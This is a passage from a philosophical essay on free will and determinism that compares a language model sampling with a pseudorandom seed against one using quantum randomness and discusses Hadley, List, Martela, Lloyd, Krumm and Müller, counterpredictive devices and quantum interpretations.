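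If P and NP were the same class, a fast program could decide whether some seed yields a given string, and the unlimited tester's method would be feasible. Secure generators can therefore exist only if P differs from NP. Most researchers believe that it does, but the question was still open in early December 2026. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which does not settle whether P differs from NP. Even a proof that P differs from NP might not establish that secure generators exist, because it would show only that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, and a secure generator needs seeds that are hard to find in nearly every case.

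A related question about replacing randomness does have an answer. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by its AI models, that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve without random digits, in memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the class that a program can solve within the same memory limit if it can use random digits and has an error probability of at most one third. For an input of a million digits, the logarithm is about 20, so the program has room to note a few positions in the input and little else.

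For example, someone in a maze could try to find out whether two rooms connect by wandering at random and remembering little more than the current room. L = BPL means that whenever a method like this works, a method that doesn't use chance also works in comparably little memory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls it one of the great conjectures of its kind short of P = BPP, the corresponding claim for fast programs that may use more memory, and says nobody seriously doubted it. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Complexity and Lean*, report that OpenAI has also posted a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. But according to Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, none of the October results brings a solution to P versus NP any closer.

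L = BPL means that real chance does not enable a system with very little memory to solve any additional yes-or-no problems. This counts against one reason for thinking that the quantum copy must be superior, namely that real chance gives a system abilities no determined system could have. It does not show that the two copies are indistinguishable, because they produce varied texts rather than yes-or-no answers and need far more memory.

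### A copy that runs on a recording

The comparison does not require secure generators. The physicist Mark Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, imagines a clockwork figure at a fairground. When somebody inserts a coin, it pours a cup of tea and then either drinks it or leaves it on the table, depending on the position of a lever that cogs move up and down. With two cogs, an onlooker may work out the pattern after a while. Ten cogs with ten gear ratios each give ten billion internal states, by Hadley's count, and an onlooker has little hope of predicting what the figure will do. Hadley points out that we could also record the output of a quantum device and encode it on the gear wheels.

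A language model could also run on such a recording. The photon device fills a disk with digits on Monday, and the program reads them as needed on Tuesday. The recorded digits have exactly the same probabilities as fresh ones, so even a critic with unlimited computing power who sees only the replies can't tell this recording copy from the quantum copy. Yet the disk, the program and the questions fix everything the program writes on Tuesday. The recording copy would remain undetectable even if P equals NP, which would make the formula copy detectable.

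### The argument from identical behaviour

We can now set out the argument in steps.

1. The formula copy and the quantum copy behave alike, so nobody can tell them apart by any feasible test of what they write.
2. The program, the seed and the questions determine what the formula copy writes, but nothing settles in advance what the quantum copy writes.
3. Suppose that the quantum copy's choices are free.
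4. If freedom depends on indeterminism, the formula copy's choices are not free.
5. Therefore, either behaviour does not settle whether a choice was free, or freedom does not depend on indeterminism.

The argument needs step 3 because somebody could hold that freedom requires both indeterminism and something else that language models lack. Both copies would then be unfree, and their identical behaviour would pose no problem. Readers who think this about language models can instead consider a woman whose decisions depend partly on quantum events in her brain, and a duplicate of her in whom a recorded list supplies the outcomes of those events. The argument only requires that such a pair is possible and that the woman is free. Free will sceptics deny that she is free, so the argument has no force against them.

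Step 2 assumes that the computer works as designed and takes the questions as given. If the questioner's words are undetermined, the formula copy's replies also depend on undetermined events. But both copies receive the same questions, so this doesn't explain any difference between them.

### The incompatibilist response

Incompatibilists can accept the argument and conclude that behaviour does not settle whether a choice was free. This conclusion is not strange in itself. A perfectly forged banknote would pass every inspection and still be a forgery, because whether a banknote is genuine depends on who printed it. Likewise, an incompatibilist can hold that whether a choice is free depends partly on whether another future was open, and the two copies differ in that respect.

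This response is consistent, but if behaviour is not evidence of an open future, incompatibilists who believe that people are free need other evidence. Many rely on the experience of choosing. Hadley objects that people often don't know how they reach decisions. In experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, brain activity associated with a choice seemed to begin before the subjects were aware of having decided. The meaning of these experiments is disputed, but Hadley also makes a simpler point that doesn't depend on them. People who feel sure they could have done otherwise are not comparing two situations in which every atom was in the same place, because nobody experiences their own brain in that much detail.

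Timing raises another problem. The consequence argument relies on the present act following from the remote past and the laws of nature, but the state of the world on Sunday didn't settle what the recording copy would write on Tuesday, because the photons didn't reach the mirror until Monday. If any undetermined event in the history of a choice is enough to make it open, Monday's photons make Tuesday's replies open in the incompatibilist's sense, even though by Tuesday only one reply to each question is possible. Incompatibilists who find this unacceptable have to require indeterminism at the moment of choice. They must then explain why a digit drawn at that moment gives the program more control than the same digit drawn the day before.

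It is hard to see how the quantum device could give the program any control that the formula doesn't. Suppose an engineer swaps the photon device for the formula while the program is in the middle of a sentence. The scores, the probabilities and everything the program has stored about the conversation stay the same. The device supplied only digits, so any control lost in the swap must have come from those digits being undetermined. Hadley makes a similar point with a Geiger counter. If radioactive decay is connected to a simple processor that moves a robot arm, an undetermined event is followed by orderly processing, yet nobody has suggested that such a machine has free will.

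The Geiger counter example shows that adding indeterminism is not sufficient for freedom. Hadley also concludes that indeterminism is unnecessary for freedom, because a deterministic mechanism can reproduce any pattern of decisions. But this shows only that the pattern does not require indeterminism. It does not refute incompatibilists, who think that freedom requires more than the right pattern.

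### The compatibilist response

Compatibilists can conclude instead that freedom does not depend on indeterminism. On this view, either both copies are free or neither is, depending on things such as whether their replies respond to reasons. This explains why the engineer's switch seems to make no difference to what the program controls.

Still, the argument does not prove compatibilism, because it leaves the incompatibilist's conclusion available. Nor should compatibilists infer that behaviour settles the matter. A machine might contain no language model, only a table that lists a reply to every possible conversation. The table would be far too large to build, but the machine would pass every test that the copies pass. It would look up its answers without weighing anything, and a compatibilist who thinks that free choices come from an agent's own assessment of reasons would deny that it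 chose them. Such compatibilists accept both alternatives in step 5, that freedom does not depend on indeterminism and that behaviour alone does not show whether somebody has it.

### The verificationist response

Verificationists hold that a claim has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. On this view, if no observation could distinguish the copies, the claim that only one of them could have done otherwise is meaningless.

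Hadley takes a similar position. He claims that there is no evidence for indeterministic free will and that no conceivable test could distinguish a deterministic agent's decisions from an indeterministic agent's. In his example, a rocket lands and a figure in a spacesuit steps out, and the figure may be a living alien or a programmed robot. He argues that unpredictable behaviour would not prove the figure indeterministic, since a clockwork figure can also be unpredictable. He concludes that indeterminism has no place in the free will debate and never should have had one.

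Hadley is right about the decisions, but his conclusion does not follow. As with the two closed boxes, anyone can tell the formula copy from the quantum copy by looking inside or by restarting the program. Hadley notes that exact replicas of a clockwork figure, set up identically, would all make the same decisions. The difference between the copies is therefore meaningful even by the verificationist's standard, although their conversations don't reveal it.

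Hadley proposes a different test, meant to detect the everyday ability to do otherwise. We challenge an agent to do something rare that has no apparent value to it, such as signing its name with the wrong hand, and see whether the challenge changes what it does. He describes a deterministic agent that passes because one of its goals is independence, which it satisfies by responding to challenges. The formula copy and the quantum copy would both pass or both fail. But a trivial machine could also pass if pressing a button marked "prove it" reversed its usual action. To exclude such a machine, we have to ask what explains the response.

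### List's three conditions

Christian List makes explanation central. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will, which he takes to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

- **Intentional agency.** The agent acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** The agent has different courses of action that it could take.
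- **Causal control.** The agent's intentions and other such states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A difference-making cause has to meet two requirements, which List illustrates with a committee member who raises an arm to vote yes. Without the intention to vote yes, the arm would have stayed down, and with that intention, it would still have gone up in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of the member's brain usually fails the first requirement, because if a few neurons had fired differently, the member would still have had the same intention and raised the arm.

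List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we need to assume that it does to explain its behaviour well. He takes this method from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that anything we can usefully and extensively predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it counts as having them. List treats successful explanation only as evidence that a system meets the conditions, just as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive but is not the ability itself.

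In another of List's examples, one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station on Monday and another takes him to King's Cross on Tuesday. A physicist who described every particle in both cabs would find it extremely hard to state what the journeys had in common. Anyone who attributes intentions to the drivers can see at once that both understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there. List argues that we should accept agency, options and control as real because our best explanations need them, which is also why we accept electrons as real. He would give up this conclusion if science came to explain people better without referring to choices.

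List attributes free will to a system only where viewing it as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation. A traditional chess computer does not meet this condition. We can describe it as an agent that considers the legal moves and prefers the one with the highest value, but we can describe it equally well, without referring to choice, as a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board. A thermostat is similar. Free will in this sense requires neither consciousness nor the capacity for moral responsibility.

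### Two microstates inside one macrostate

List insists on real alternatives, yet he holds that a program with a deterministic algorithm can have them, because in his view what is possible depends on the level of description. A microstate is a complete state of a system, and a macrostate is a coarser state, such as a temperature or a desire for chocolate, that many microstates can produce. The laws may allow only one future for each microstate and still allow several for the macrostate.

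The formula copy provides a simple example. Suppose we can properly describe it as an agent that wants a hot drink, likes tea a little more than coffee and believes that both are available. This description is the macrostate, and it leaves out the seed. Two microstates fit it:

| Microstate | Macrostate | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| The seed's next number is 0.31 | Wants a hot drink, slightly prefers tea | "tea" |
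| The seed's next number is 0.72 | Wants a hot drink, slightly prefers tea | "coffee" |

Each microstate has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic at the level of the seed. At the level of agency, the same present state can lead to tea or to coffee. In general, a later macrostate is possible if at least one microstate in the present macrostate leads to it. Two states of a human brain could replace the two seeds without changing the structure of the example.

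The copy of the program that draws on a formula and the copy that draws on a quantum device have the same description at the level of agency, so they have the same alternatives. List therefore has no reason to require an indeterministic algorithm, and he accepts that freedom does not depend on indeterminism in physics. He still requires indeterminism at the level of agency, and if our best psychology turned out to be deterministic, he would count that as refuting free will.

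List doesn't require unpredictability either. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants. Friends who know this predict his order correctly, but wine was on the menu and he could have ordered it. The example raises some difficulty for the rest of his account, because if every microstate compatible with his tastes and beliefs led to the non-alcoholic drink, there would be no branching at the level of agency and, by his own standard, no alternative. List has to hold that the wine remained possible, however unlikely he was to order it. He does so because theories of choice distinguish the options a person has from the option the person will take.

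The condition of causal control also implies that a program has a better claim to control a sampled word when chance, or the formula that imitates it, has less influence on the word. When the formula copy writes "tea" with a probability of 0.6, its preference for tea is a weak cause, because with the same preference and another seed it would often have written "coffee". If the customer has just mentioned that the coffee has run out, and "tea" now has a probability of 0.999, the program's belief that only tea is left makes a reliable difference to its answer. The same is true of the quantum copy.

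### Do such possibilities only reflect ignorance?

Critics object that List's alternatives come from incomplete information. If the seed's next number was 0.31, "coffee" was never going to appear. That output seems possible only because the description leaves out the seed. Anyone who looked up the seed would see there was only one future.

List replies that the critic has changed the question. Determinism at the level of agency is the claim that each state at that level fixes the later ones, and this is false of the program whatever its seed is. He adds that we normally rely on each science to tell us what exists in its own domain. Unemployment does not appear in quantum mechanics, but it is real because economists need it to explain things. Their explanations also need options, and they distinguish the options a shopper has from those the shopper notices, so they evidently don't regard options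 as merely imagined. There may also be no most detailed level to appeal to. In joint work with Marcus Pivato, List described a hypothetical world with endlessly many levels, deterministic at the even-numbered ones and indeterministic at the odd-numbered ones. In such a world, the facts at no single level would settle whether the future was open.

The reply answers the objection that the openness only reflects ignorance. Laplace's intelligence would know the seed and still agree that the macrostate can lead to either word, because that depends on how the two descriptions are related, not on what anyone knows.

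But an incompatibilist can put the objection without mentioning knowledge. The agent was in one microstate, and from that microstate it could reach only one of the words. Branching at a coarser level doesn't change this, and it is common in systems that choose nothing, such as the doubling map. With two cells, the map's present reading can lead to either a 0 or a 1.

List agrees that branching isn't enough, and he distinguishes randomness from an agent's having options. His argument therefore depends mostly on his claim that good explanations of behaviour require real options. Many compatibilists would accept the explanations but interpret the options conditionally, as things the agent would do if it chose to. List thinks this reading is too weak, but the success of the explanations does not show that it is wrong. His account gives a precise sense in which a determined agent has alternatives,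 but an incompatibilist can accept this and still hold that free will requires alternatives in another sense.

### Martela's claim about existing systems

List sets out criteria but does not try to decide whether any current AI system meets them. He reports that Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher, used the same three conditions in 2025 to argue that agents built on large language models already have "functional free will", which Martela contrasted with physical free will. List finds their approaches broadly consistent but rejects the contrast, because it could suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind. List thinks free will exists only at the level of agency, so there is no physical version of it.

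An incompatibilist would say that functional free will is indeed lesser, and dropping the word "functional" doesn't answer that objection. For those who accept the three conditions, Martela's claim depends on whether language-model agents really have beliefs and goals. Emily Bender and colleagues compared language models to parrots that repeat statistical patterns, and such models do give inconsistent answers when users reword a question. But List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a program trained to predict text might develop states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. They regard the question as largely empirical. List also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates. Their finding is evidence that the models have something like beliefs,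 but it is weaker evidence that they have goals.

List suggests that we may view a system as we view people if it is so complex that explaining it without intentions is practically infeasible. This standard is hard to reconcile with his view that agency is real and does not depend on the observer, since what is feasible depends on who is explaining and with what tools. If engineers learned to explain every reply of a language model from its internal calculations, the case for its free will would weaken, although the model itself would not have changed. List could answer that the explanation in terms of goals would still be better, as it is for the taxi drivers. He would then have to rely on what that explanation captures, and his answer would apply equally to the formula copy and the quantum copy.

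## A deterministic device that no predictor can tell its own future

Anyone who knew the formula copy's seed and the questions it would receive could work out every word it would write. But a very simple deterministic circuit can be impossible to predict, however much the predictor knows, if the predictor has to feed its prediction into the circuit.

The device has a slot and a display. At 11:59 somebody inserts a card predicting whether the display will show 0 or 1 at noon. The circuit reads the card and shows the other digit.

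| Card at 11:59 | Display at noon |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Nothing in the circuit is random. The card and the wiring together determine what the display shows, but neither card predicts it correctly. If P is the number on the card and A is the number on the display, a correct prediction requires P = A, but the device makes A = 1 − P. P would then have to equal 1 − P, which is true only if P is one half, and no card has that number. Even a predictor with a complete description of the world and unlimited computing power would fail, because it has only these two cards to choose from.

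An observer can correctly predict what the display will show, as long as nobody puts the prediction on the card. Suppose the predictor is a computer that prints 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. A bystander who knows this can write "1" in a notebook at 11:58 and be right. The computer can reach the same conclusion and store it in its memory, but printing it on the card would make it false.

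### When an announced prediction can come true

A system that reacts to predictions does not always falsify them. A circuit has four possible rules for turning the digit on a card into a digit on a display: always show 0, always show 1, copy the card's digit, or reverse it. At least one card correctly predicts the display under each of the first three rules, but no card does under reversal.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, analyse the puzzle with equations like these and regard the solvable cases as exceptional. The count of four rules suggests that they are not. If we picked a rule at random for a device with very many possible outputs, the probability that at least one announcement would come true would still be about 63%. A device that defeats every announcement usually has to be built for that purpose.

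Election forecasts can also affect what they predict, since they influence who turns out to vote. Suppose a party would get 60% of the vote if it were forecast to get 0%, and loses a fifth of a point to complacency for every point in the forecast. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 48%. But a forecast of 50% produces exactly 50%, so a pollster who knows about the effect can allow for it. The device with the cards has no intermediate value that a predictor could announce and be right.

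In 1968 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described a more extreme case, in which a man reads a book that correctly describes his whole life, including his reading of it. Rummens and Cuypers accept that a deterministic world could contain such a book, but only if the man's reaction to every page happened to match what was written on it.

### From Popper to Lewis and Richardson

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predicting machine cannot predict its own future, even in classical physics. One of his reasons was that the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include the act of describing. Another, which drew on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof, was that the machine could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could make the machine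 answer every such question with an error message, and that the machine could easily predict this response.

Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper took the limits on self-prediction to show that the universe itself is indeterministic. That inference depends on Popper's defining determinism in terms of predictability.

Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, applied the idea to people. Suppose Peter's brain is deterministic, and a computer monitors it without disturbing it. The computer predicts from the state of his brain and the laws governing it that he will choose tea. He does choose tea if nobody tells him the prediction, but reading it would change his brain, and the same laws may then lead him to choose coffee. MacKay concluded that Peter's choice is logically indeterminate until he makes it.

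The conclusion depends on an odd standard of truth. According to Rummens and Cuypers, MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not Peter heard and believed it. But "Peter will choose tea" can be true when nobody tells him so, even if he would have chosen coffee had he been told. His choice depends on earlier events, which can include hearing the prediction.

In 1965 Michael Scriven described a version in which the predictor doesn't announce its prediction. The agent has the same information and computing ability as the predictor, works out what the predictor will predict, and does the opposite. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a false prediction or none, and he called this an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. Rummens and Cuypers point out that he confused what the information implies with what somebody can derive from it. In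 a deterministic world, complete information about the past implies the choice. Deriving the choice is a physical process, which takes time and may affect the result.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson's 1966 reply to Scriven concerns the time that the predictor and the agent need for their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, including the agent's own calculation of the prediction, and the agent has to work out the predictor's calculation. Whichever finishes first, the other can take the result into account, so we cannot simply assume that both have enough time.

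Rummens and Cuypers answer that a real prediction must come at a fixed time, early enough for the agent to respond. This is a good answer for the device with the cards, which reads the prediction and has nothing to calculate. It is less convincing for Scriven's version, where they can say that for every predictor there could be a faster agent. That doesn't show that any one agent can beat every predictor.

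### Prediction from inside the world

Rummens and Cuypers trace the puzzle to the difference between an observer outside the universe and a predictor that is part of it. Let U be the complete state of a deterministic world at dawn. U fixes both the number on the card and the number on the display:

P = g(U) and A = h(U).

An observer outside the world makes a separate prediction, P*, and can always set P* = A. A predictor inside the world has only P, which U has already fixed. A is also fixed, and nothing guarantees that the two are equal. For example, if the computer prints 0 when it finds no correct answer, then P = 0 and A = 1, and the outside observer's prediction is P* = 1.

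The important difference, though, is whether the prediction affects the event. The bystander with the notebook was inside the world and still predicted the display correctly. Similarly, Rummens and Cuypers note that astronomers can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have no appreciable effect on its orbit.

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) asks why anyone should expect a deterministic world to contain a perfect predictor. Such a predictor would hold information that fixes the device's output, and could feed that information into the device beforehand. Ismael compares this to a time travel puzzle in which a rocket fires a probe into the past unless a sensor has already detected the probe's arrival. This leads to a contradiction, because the rocket fires if and only if it doesn't.

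Ismael answers that no part of the world can have complete information about the world's state. In Newtonian physics, however many past events a computer has recorded, a body missing from its records could change what happens next. The computer would also need confirmation that its records were complete, which recording more events could not provide. In relativity, light can always arrive from regions the computer could not have observed when it made its prediction, as when the light of Sirius reached Mary and led her to stay outside.

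This explains why determinism does not guarantee a perfect predictor inside the world, but it does not fully explain the device with the cards, because in a well-shielded room a bystander needs only local facts to predict what the device will do. Ismael therefore adds that any calculation of the display from the past has to include the prediction on the card, and the prediction interferes with the result.

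Ismael also draws a stronger conclusion from relativity. In this view, events too far away to have influenced us yet are no more settled than the future, so the events in our past do not by themselves determine what happens next. But Ismael accepts that in classical relativistic physics the state of the world across all of space fixes everything later, which is enough for the consequence argument. We can choose a set of events, all before Mary's birth and some of them light years away, that together fix her decision. She could not have influenced any of them.

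Victor Gijsbers, whose work Takács discusses, argues that the puzzle has the same structure as Alan Turing's halting problem and does not come from the predictor's place inside the world. If an outside observer uses an algorithm to predict what a device inside the world will show, the device could run the same algorithm on the same data and then show the opposite of the result. The observer's prediction would be wrong even though nobody had revealed it. Calculating for longer would not help, because the algorithm would have to work out what a device running the same algorithm would do, and it might never finish.

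Takács reports that Rummens later rejected this as an artificial construction with no bearing on human agents. The construction does show that an observer outside the world can still predict wrongly by sticking to one method. An observer who switched methods could be right, because the device has no contact with the observer and would not switch in response. The device's behaviour remains determined whichever method the observer uses.

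### What this means for freedom

Takács defines "scientific determinism" so that it includes complete predictability, and argues that refuting it removes the greatest obstacle to free will. The device refutes complete predictability, at least for predictors that have to announce their predictions. But prediction plays no part in the consequence argument, and the past and the laws of nature still determine the number the device displays.

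Some philosophers see a more modest kind of freedom here. *The Paradox of Predictability* (Ismael 2016) argues that people can adopt a policy of acting against any prediction they hear, and that this freedom is compatible with deterministic laws. But the circuit can also act against any prediction it receives, and nobody thinks it controls its choices. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that unpredictability is not sufficient for freedom and, like List, they do not think it is necessary either.

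They suggest that a different ability, which they call take-it-or-leave-it control, may matter. Unlike the circuit, people can accept some predictions and reject others. Someone who discovers that a prediction is meant to manipulate them may do the opposite, while a harmless prediction leaves their plans unchanged. A deterministic mechanism could work this way. It looks like control because the person responds to reasons, and a compatibilist can value that whether or not it makes anyone harder to predict.

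### The halting problem

The device reads its prediction from a card, but a program can calculate a prediction of its own behaviour and then do the opposite. Turing used this idea in the 1930s to prove that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop or run forever. The limit also applies to physical systems. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a pinball machine, devised by the physicist Cristopher Moore, whose bumpers can make the path of a ball carry out any computation. The ball leaves the box only if the computation ends, so no general method can predict whether it will leave, even from its exact starting point. In the doubling map, by contrast, prediction fails because of errors in measuring the starting point.

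In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd applies the proof to decisions. He treats a decider as a program that receives a yes-or-no problem and outputs 1 for yes, outputs 0 for no, or runs forever. We can number all the deciders and all the problems. Suppose somebody claims to have a program that correctly fills in the following table, which continues endlessly to the right and downwards, with an F wherever a decider never decides.

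| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider 1** | **1** | 0 | 0 | F |
| **Decider 2** | 0 | **F** | 1 | 1 |
| **Decider 3** | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| **Decider 4** | F | 0 | 1 | **1** |

We can use this predictor to build a contrary decider. Given problem *k*, it uses the predictor to compute what decider *k* does with problem *k*, an entry on the table's diagonal. It outputs 0 if the entry is 1, and 1 if the entry is 0 or F. The diagonal begins 1, F, 0, 1, so the contrary decider outputs 0, 1, 1, 0 for the first four problems.

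The contrary decider is itself a program, so it has a number, say 5,000. When given problem 5,000, it runs the predictor on decider 5,000, which is itself. If the predictor returns 1, the contrary decider outputs 0. If the predictor returns 0 or F, it outputs 1. The predictor is wrong in every case, so no program can fill in the whole table.

The proof rules out any single method that predicts every decider, but it doesn't show that any particular decision is unpredictable. It also doesn't depend on indeterminism, since the contrary decider follows fixed rules. Lloyd notes that the result would be the same for deciders that made random guesses.

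### Predicting a decision before the deadline

People have limited time to decide, so Lloyd considers deciders with a deadline of T steps, where T depends on the lengths of the descriptions of the decider and the problem. He counts a failure to answer by then as a no. A general predictor does exist for these deciders, because we can run any of them until its deadline and see what it decides.

But such a predictor can't always be quick. Lloyd shows this with a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. If a predictor could fill in any entry of the new table within T steps, a contrary decider could use it to find the diagonal entry, reverse the answer and still meet the deadline, since reversing one digit takes almost no time. The decider would then have a row in the table, and its answer to the problem with its own number would have to differ from itself. That is impossible,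 so any general method of predicting these decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders take to make them.

The theorem allows shortcuts in particular cases, so it does not establish Lloyd's further claim that nobody can know a decision in advance without a process at least as involved as the decider's own. If a program counts to a billion and then answers yes, anyone who reads its code can predict the answer immediately. Lloyd himself gives a human example. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew in advance that he would.

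### Lloyd's test

Lloyd uses these results to explain why people feel free. He proposes a test that a system gives to itself, with four questions:

1. Am I a decider? A decider takes in information, processes it and issues a decision, as a thermostat does.
2. Do I make my decisions using recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
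4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A system passes by truthfully answering yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth. According to Lloyd, a system that answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. A phone's operating system could pass, since it decides which apps run, can simulate other programs, and has to allocate memory for its own use. Lloyd adds that it would not need to be conscious to pass. A gadget that always printed "yes, yes, yes, no" would be cheating, but it would fool nobody else, because the test is only for the benefit of the system taking it.

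Passing Lloyd's test shows that a system will tend to believe it has free will, whether or not the world is deterministic, but not that the system is free. Lloyd says compatibilists can take his results as justifying a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them as explaining an illusion.

Even the claim about belief needs more support than the theorems provide. Someone multiplying two long numbers by hand doesn't know the answer until the end, but doesn't feel free to choose it. Feeling free seems to require a sense of having options as well as not knowing the outcome.

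### From irreducibility to sourcehood

The physicist Stephen Wolfram had earlier connected free will with what he called computational irreducibility. Astronomers can use a formula to find where a planet will be in a century without calculating its position on every day in between. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, and the only way to find out what happens is to work through the steps. A process can be unpredictable without being irreducible. The doubling map is chaotic, but anyone who knows the starting number exactly can skip to the thousandth entry by reading that number's thousandth binary digit.

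Wolfram suggested that irreducibility makes the will appear free. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), Krumm and Müller accept this objection and look for something closer to actual freedom.

Krumm and Müller imagine John Smith, a cook who chooses from thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists had scanned his apartment and his brain in perfect detail, and locked the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what follows. The computer may finish before breakfast or long after. Krumm and Müller argue that this makes no difference to whether John chose freely, so a theory of free will should not depend on how long prediction takes. This counts against giving much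 weight to Lloyd's time limits.

Krumm and Müller think it matters whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife to get the right answer. If it could predict the omelette by some unrelated method, John might worry that his thoughts were irrelevant. But if every successful prediction had to contain a counterpart of those thoughts, and we identify John with the pattern of processes in his brain, then the computer predicted his choice only by running another version of him. They call this computational sourcehood.

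They conjecture that it is common. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program, and they expect every such machine to reproduce most programs' outputs by simulating them step by step. Textbook universal machines do work this way. But it is hard to say exactly what counts as containing a simulation, and Krumm and Müller found problems with several definitions:

- **Shortcuts.** A program might calculate an enormous prime number and then output nothing. A universal machine can recognise this program and skip the calculation, so the conjecture cannot hold for all programs.
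- **Clocks.** Suppose a machine contains a simulation if some procedure can extract the simulated program's successive states from it. Then a mere clock contains a simulation of every program, because the procedure can read the time and run the program itself for that many steps. Requiring the procedure to be fast does not exclude this trick.
- **Encryption.** A universal machine can simulate a program step by step while keeping nearly all of its memory encrypted. No simple procedure could then find the simulation, although it is there.

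Their final proposal requires similar states of the program to correspond to similar states of the machine. They have not defined "similar" precisely or proved the conjecture.

### Does the cost of a computation matter?

Clech (2026) argues in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* that unavoidable simulation, even if proved, does not make an agent the source of an act, in the sense incompatibilists require, if a complete earlier mechanism already fixes the act. Computing John's breakfast may take a trillion steps, while computing the opposite of a digit takes one. The extra steps mean more work for a predictor, but in both cases the earlier state and the laws allow only one result.

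As compatibilists, Krumm and Müller can accept that the omelette was determined and say that their account concerns how it came about. An incompatibilist will then ask why we should trace the omelette back only as far as John. A perfect simulation that started a century before his birth would still have to include his thoughts, but it would also include everything that produced them.

Compatibilists also have reason to want more than sourcehood. If sourcehood is as common as Krumm and Müller conjecture, many programs that weigh no reasons have it, so it cannot be enough for control. It does not seem necessary either. Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch order from his habits, without simulating his thoughts about the menu, but that doesn't mean he didn't choose it.

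The story of the cook does show that a choice can depend on a person's thoughts even if an earlier state had already settled it. The state of John's apartment the night before led to the omelette through his thoughts that morning, and without the memory of his wife he might have made something else. The scientists in one version of the story are therefore mistaken when they tell him that these thoughts had no effect because the earlier state had already settled what he would make.

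## A quantum measurement with a deterministic and an indeterministic explanation

We know that the doubling map and the circuit that reverses its card are deterministic because somebody wrote their rules. With atoms and photons, we have to infer the rules from experiments, and physicists who agree about nearly every experimental result still disagree about whether anything determines the outcome of a measurement in advance. So far, we have only assumed that the photon's behaviour at the half-silvered mirror is undetermined.

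A silver atom flies between the poles of a specially shaped magnet towards a screen, and the magnet deflects it either up or down. The direction shows the atom's spin, a property that makes it behave like a tiny magnet. Physicists can prepare atoms so that half go up and half go down, and no measurement beforehand lets them predict which way a particular atom will go.

### The Born rule

Quantum theory describes the atom with a wave function, which here has one part for "up" and one for "down". Each part has a number called its amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. For the silver atom, both amplitudes are about 0.71, so each result has a probability of one half. Amplitudes can also be unequal. If a pair of photons has an amplitude of 0.383 for both being horizontally polarized and 0.924 for both being vertically polarized,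 a test will find both horizontal about 15% of the time and both vertical about 85%.

The Born rule doesn't explain why one particular atom went up. In the textbook theory, as Allori and Bricmont describe it, the wave function obeys two laws. While nobody is measuring the atom, the wave function changes smoothly and deterministically according to Schrödinger's equation. When somebody measures the atom, the wave function jumps at random to one of its parts. Physicists call this jump collapse. The textbook theory doesn't define measurement or explain why measurements need their own law. Several more complete accounts have been proposed to fill these gaps.

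### Three accounts of one atom

In collapse theories, the jump follows a law that applies whether or not anybody is measuring. In the best-known one, by Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber, every particle has a very small chance of collapsing spontaneously at any moment. A single particle would typically go hundreds of millions of years without a collapse, but a detector contains so many particles that one collapses almost at once, and this also settles the result for the atom. If the atom goes up, nothing in the past explains why it went up rather than down.

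Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm rediscovered in 1952, is deterministic. The atom always has a definite position, and the wave function guides its motion and never collapses. In this experiment the wave function enters the magnet as a small packet and splits into an upper and a lower part. If the packet is symmetrical, an atom that starts in its upper half goes up, and one that starts in its lower half goes down. The results look random because the starting position varies from atom to atom. Bohmians assume that these positions are distributed according to the Born rule, and the equations then preserve that distribution.

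If an experimenter reverses the magnet's field, an atom in the upper half of the packet still flies up, but flying up now counts as the opposite spin. The atom's position and the apparatus therefore produce the result together, and the experiment does not reveal a spin that the atom already had.

With the doubling map, a better instrument allows a longer forecast, but in Bohmian mechanics no instrument can locate the atom more precisely than the wave function allows. An observer can learn the atom's position only by interacting with it, and Allori and Bricmont explain that the limit arises because the instruments are subject to the same spread of positions as the atom. Laplace's intelligence could still predict the result, because it would know the position without measuring anything.

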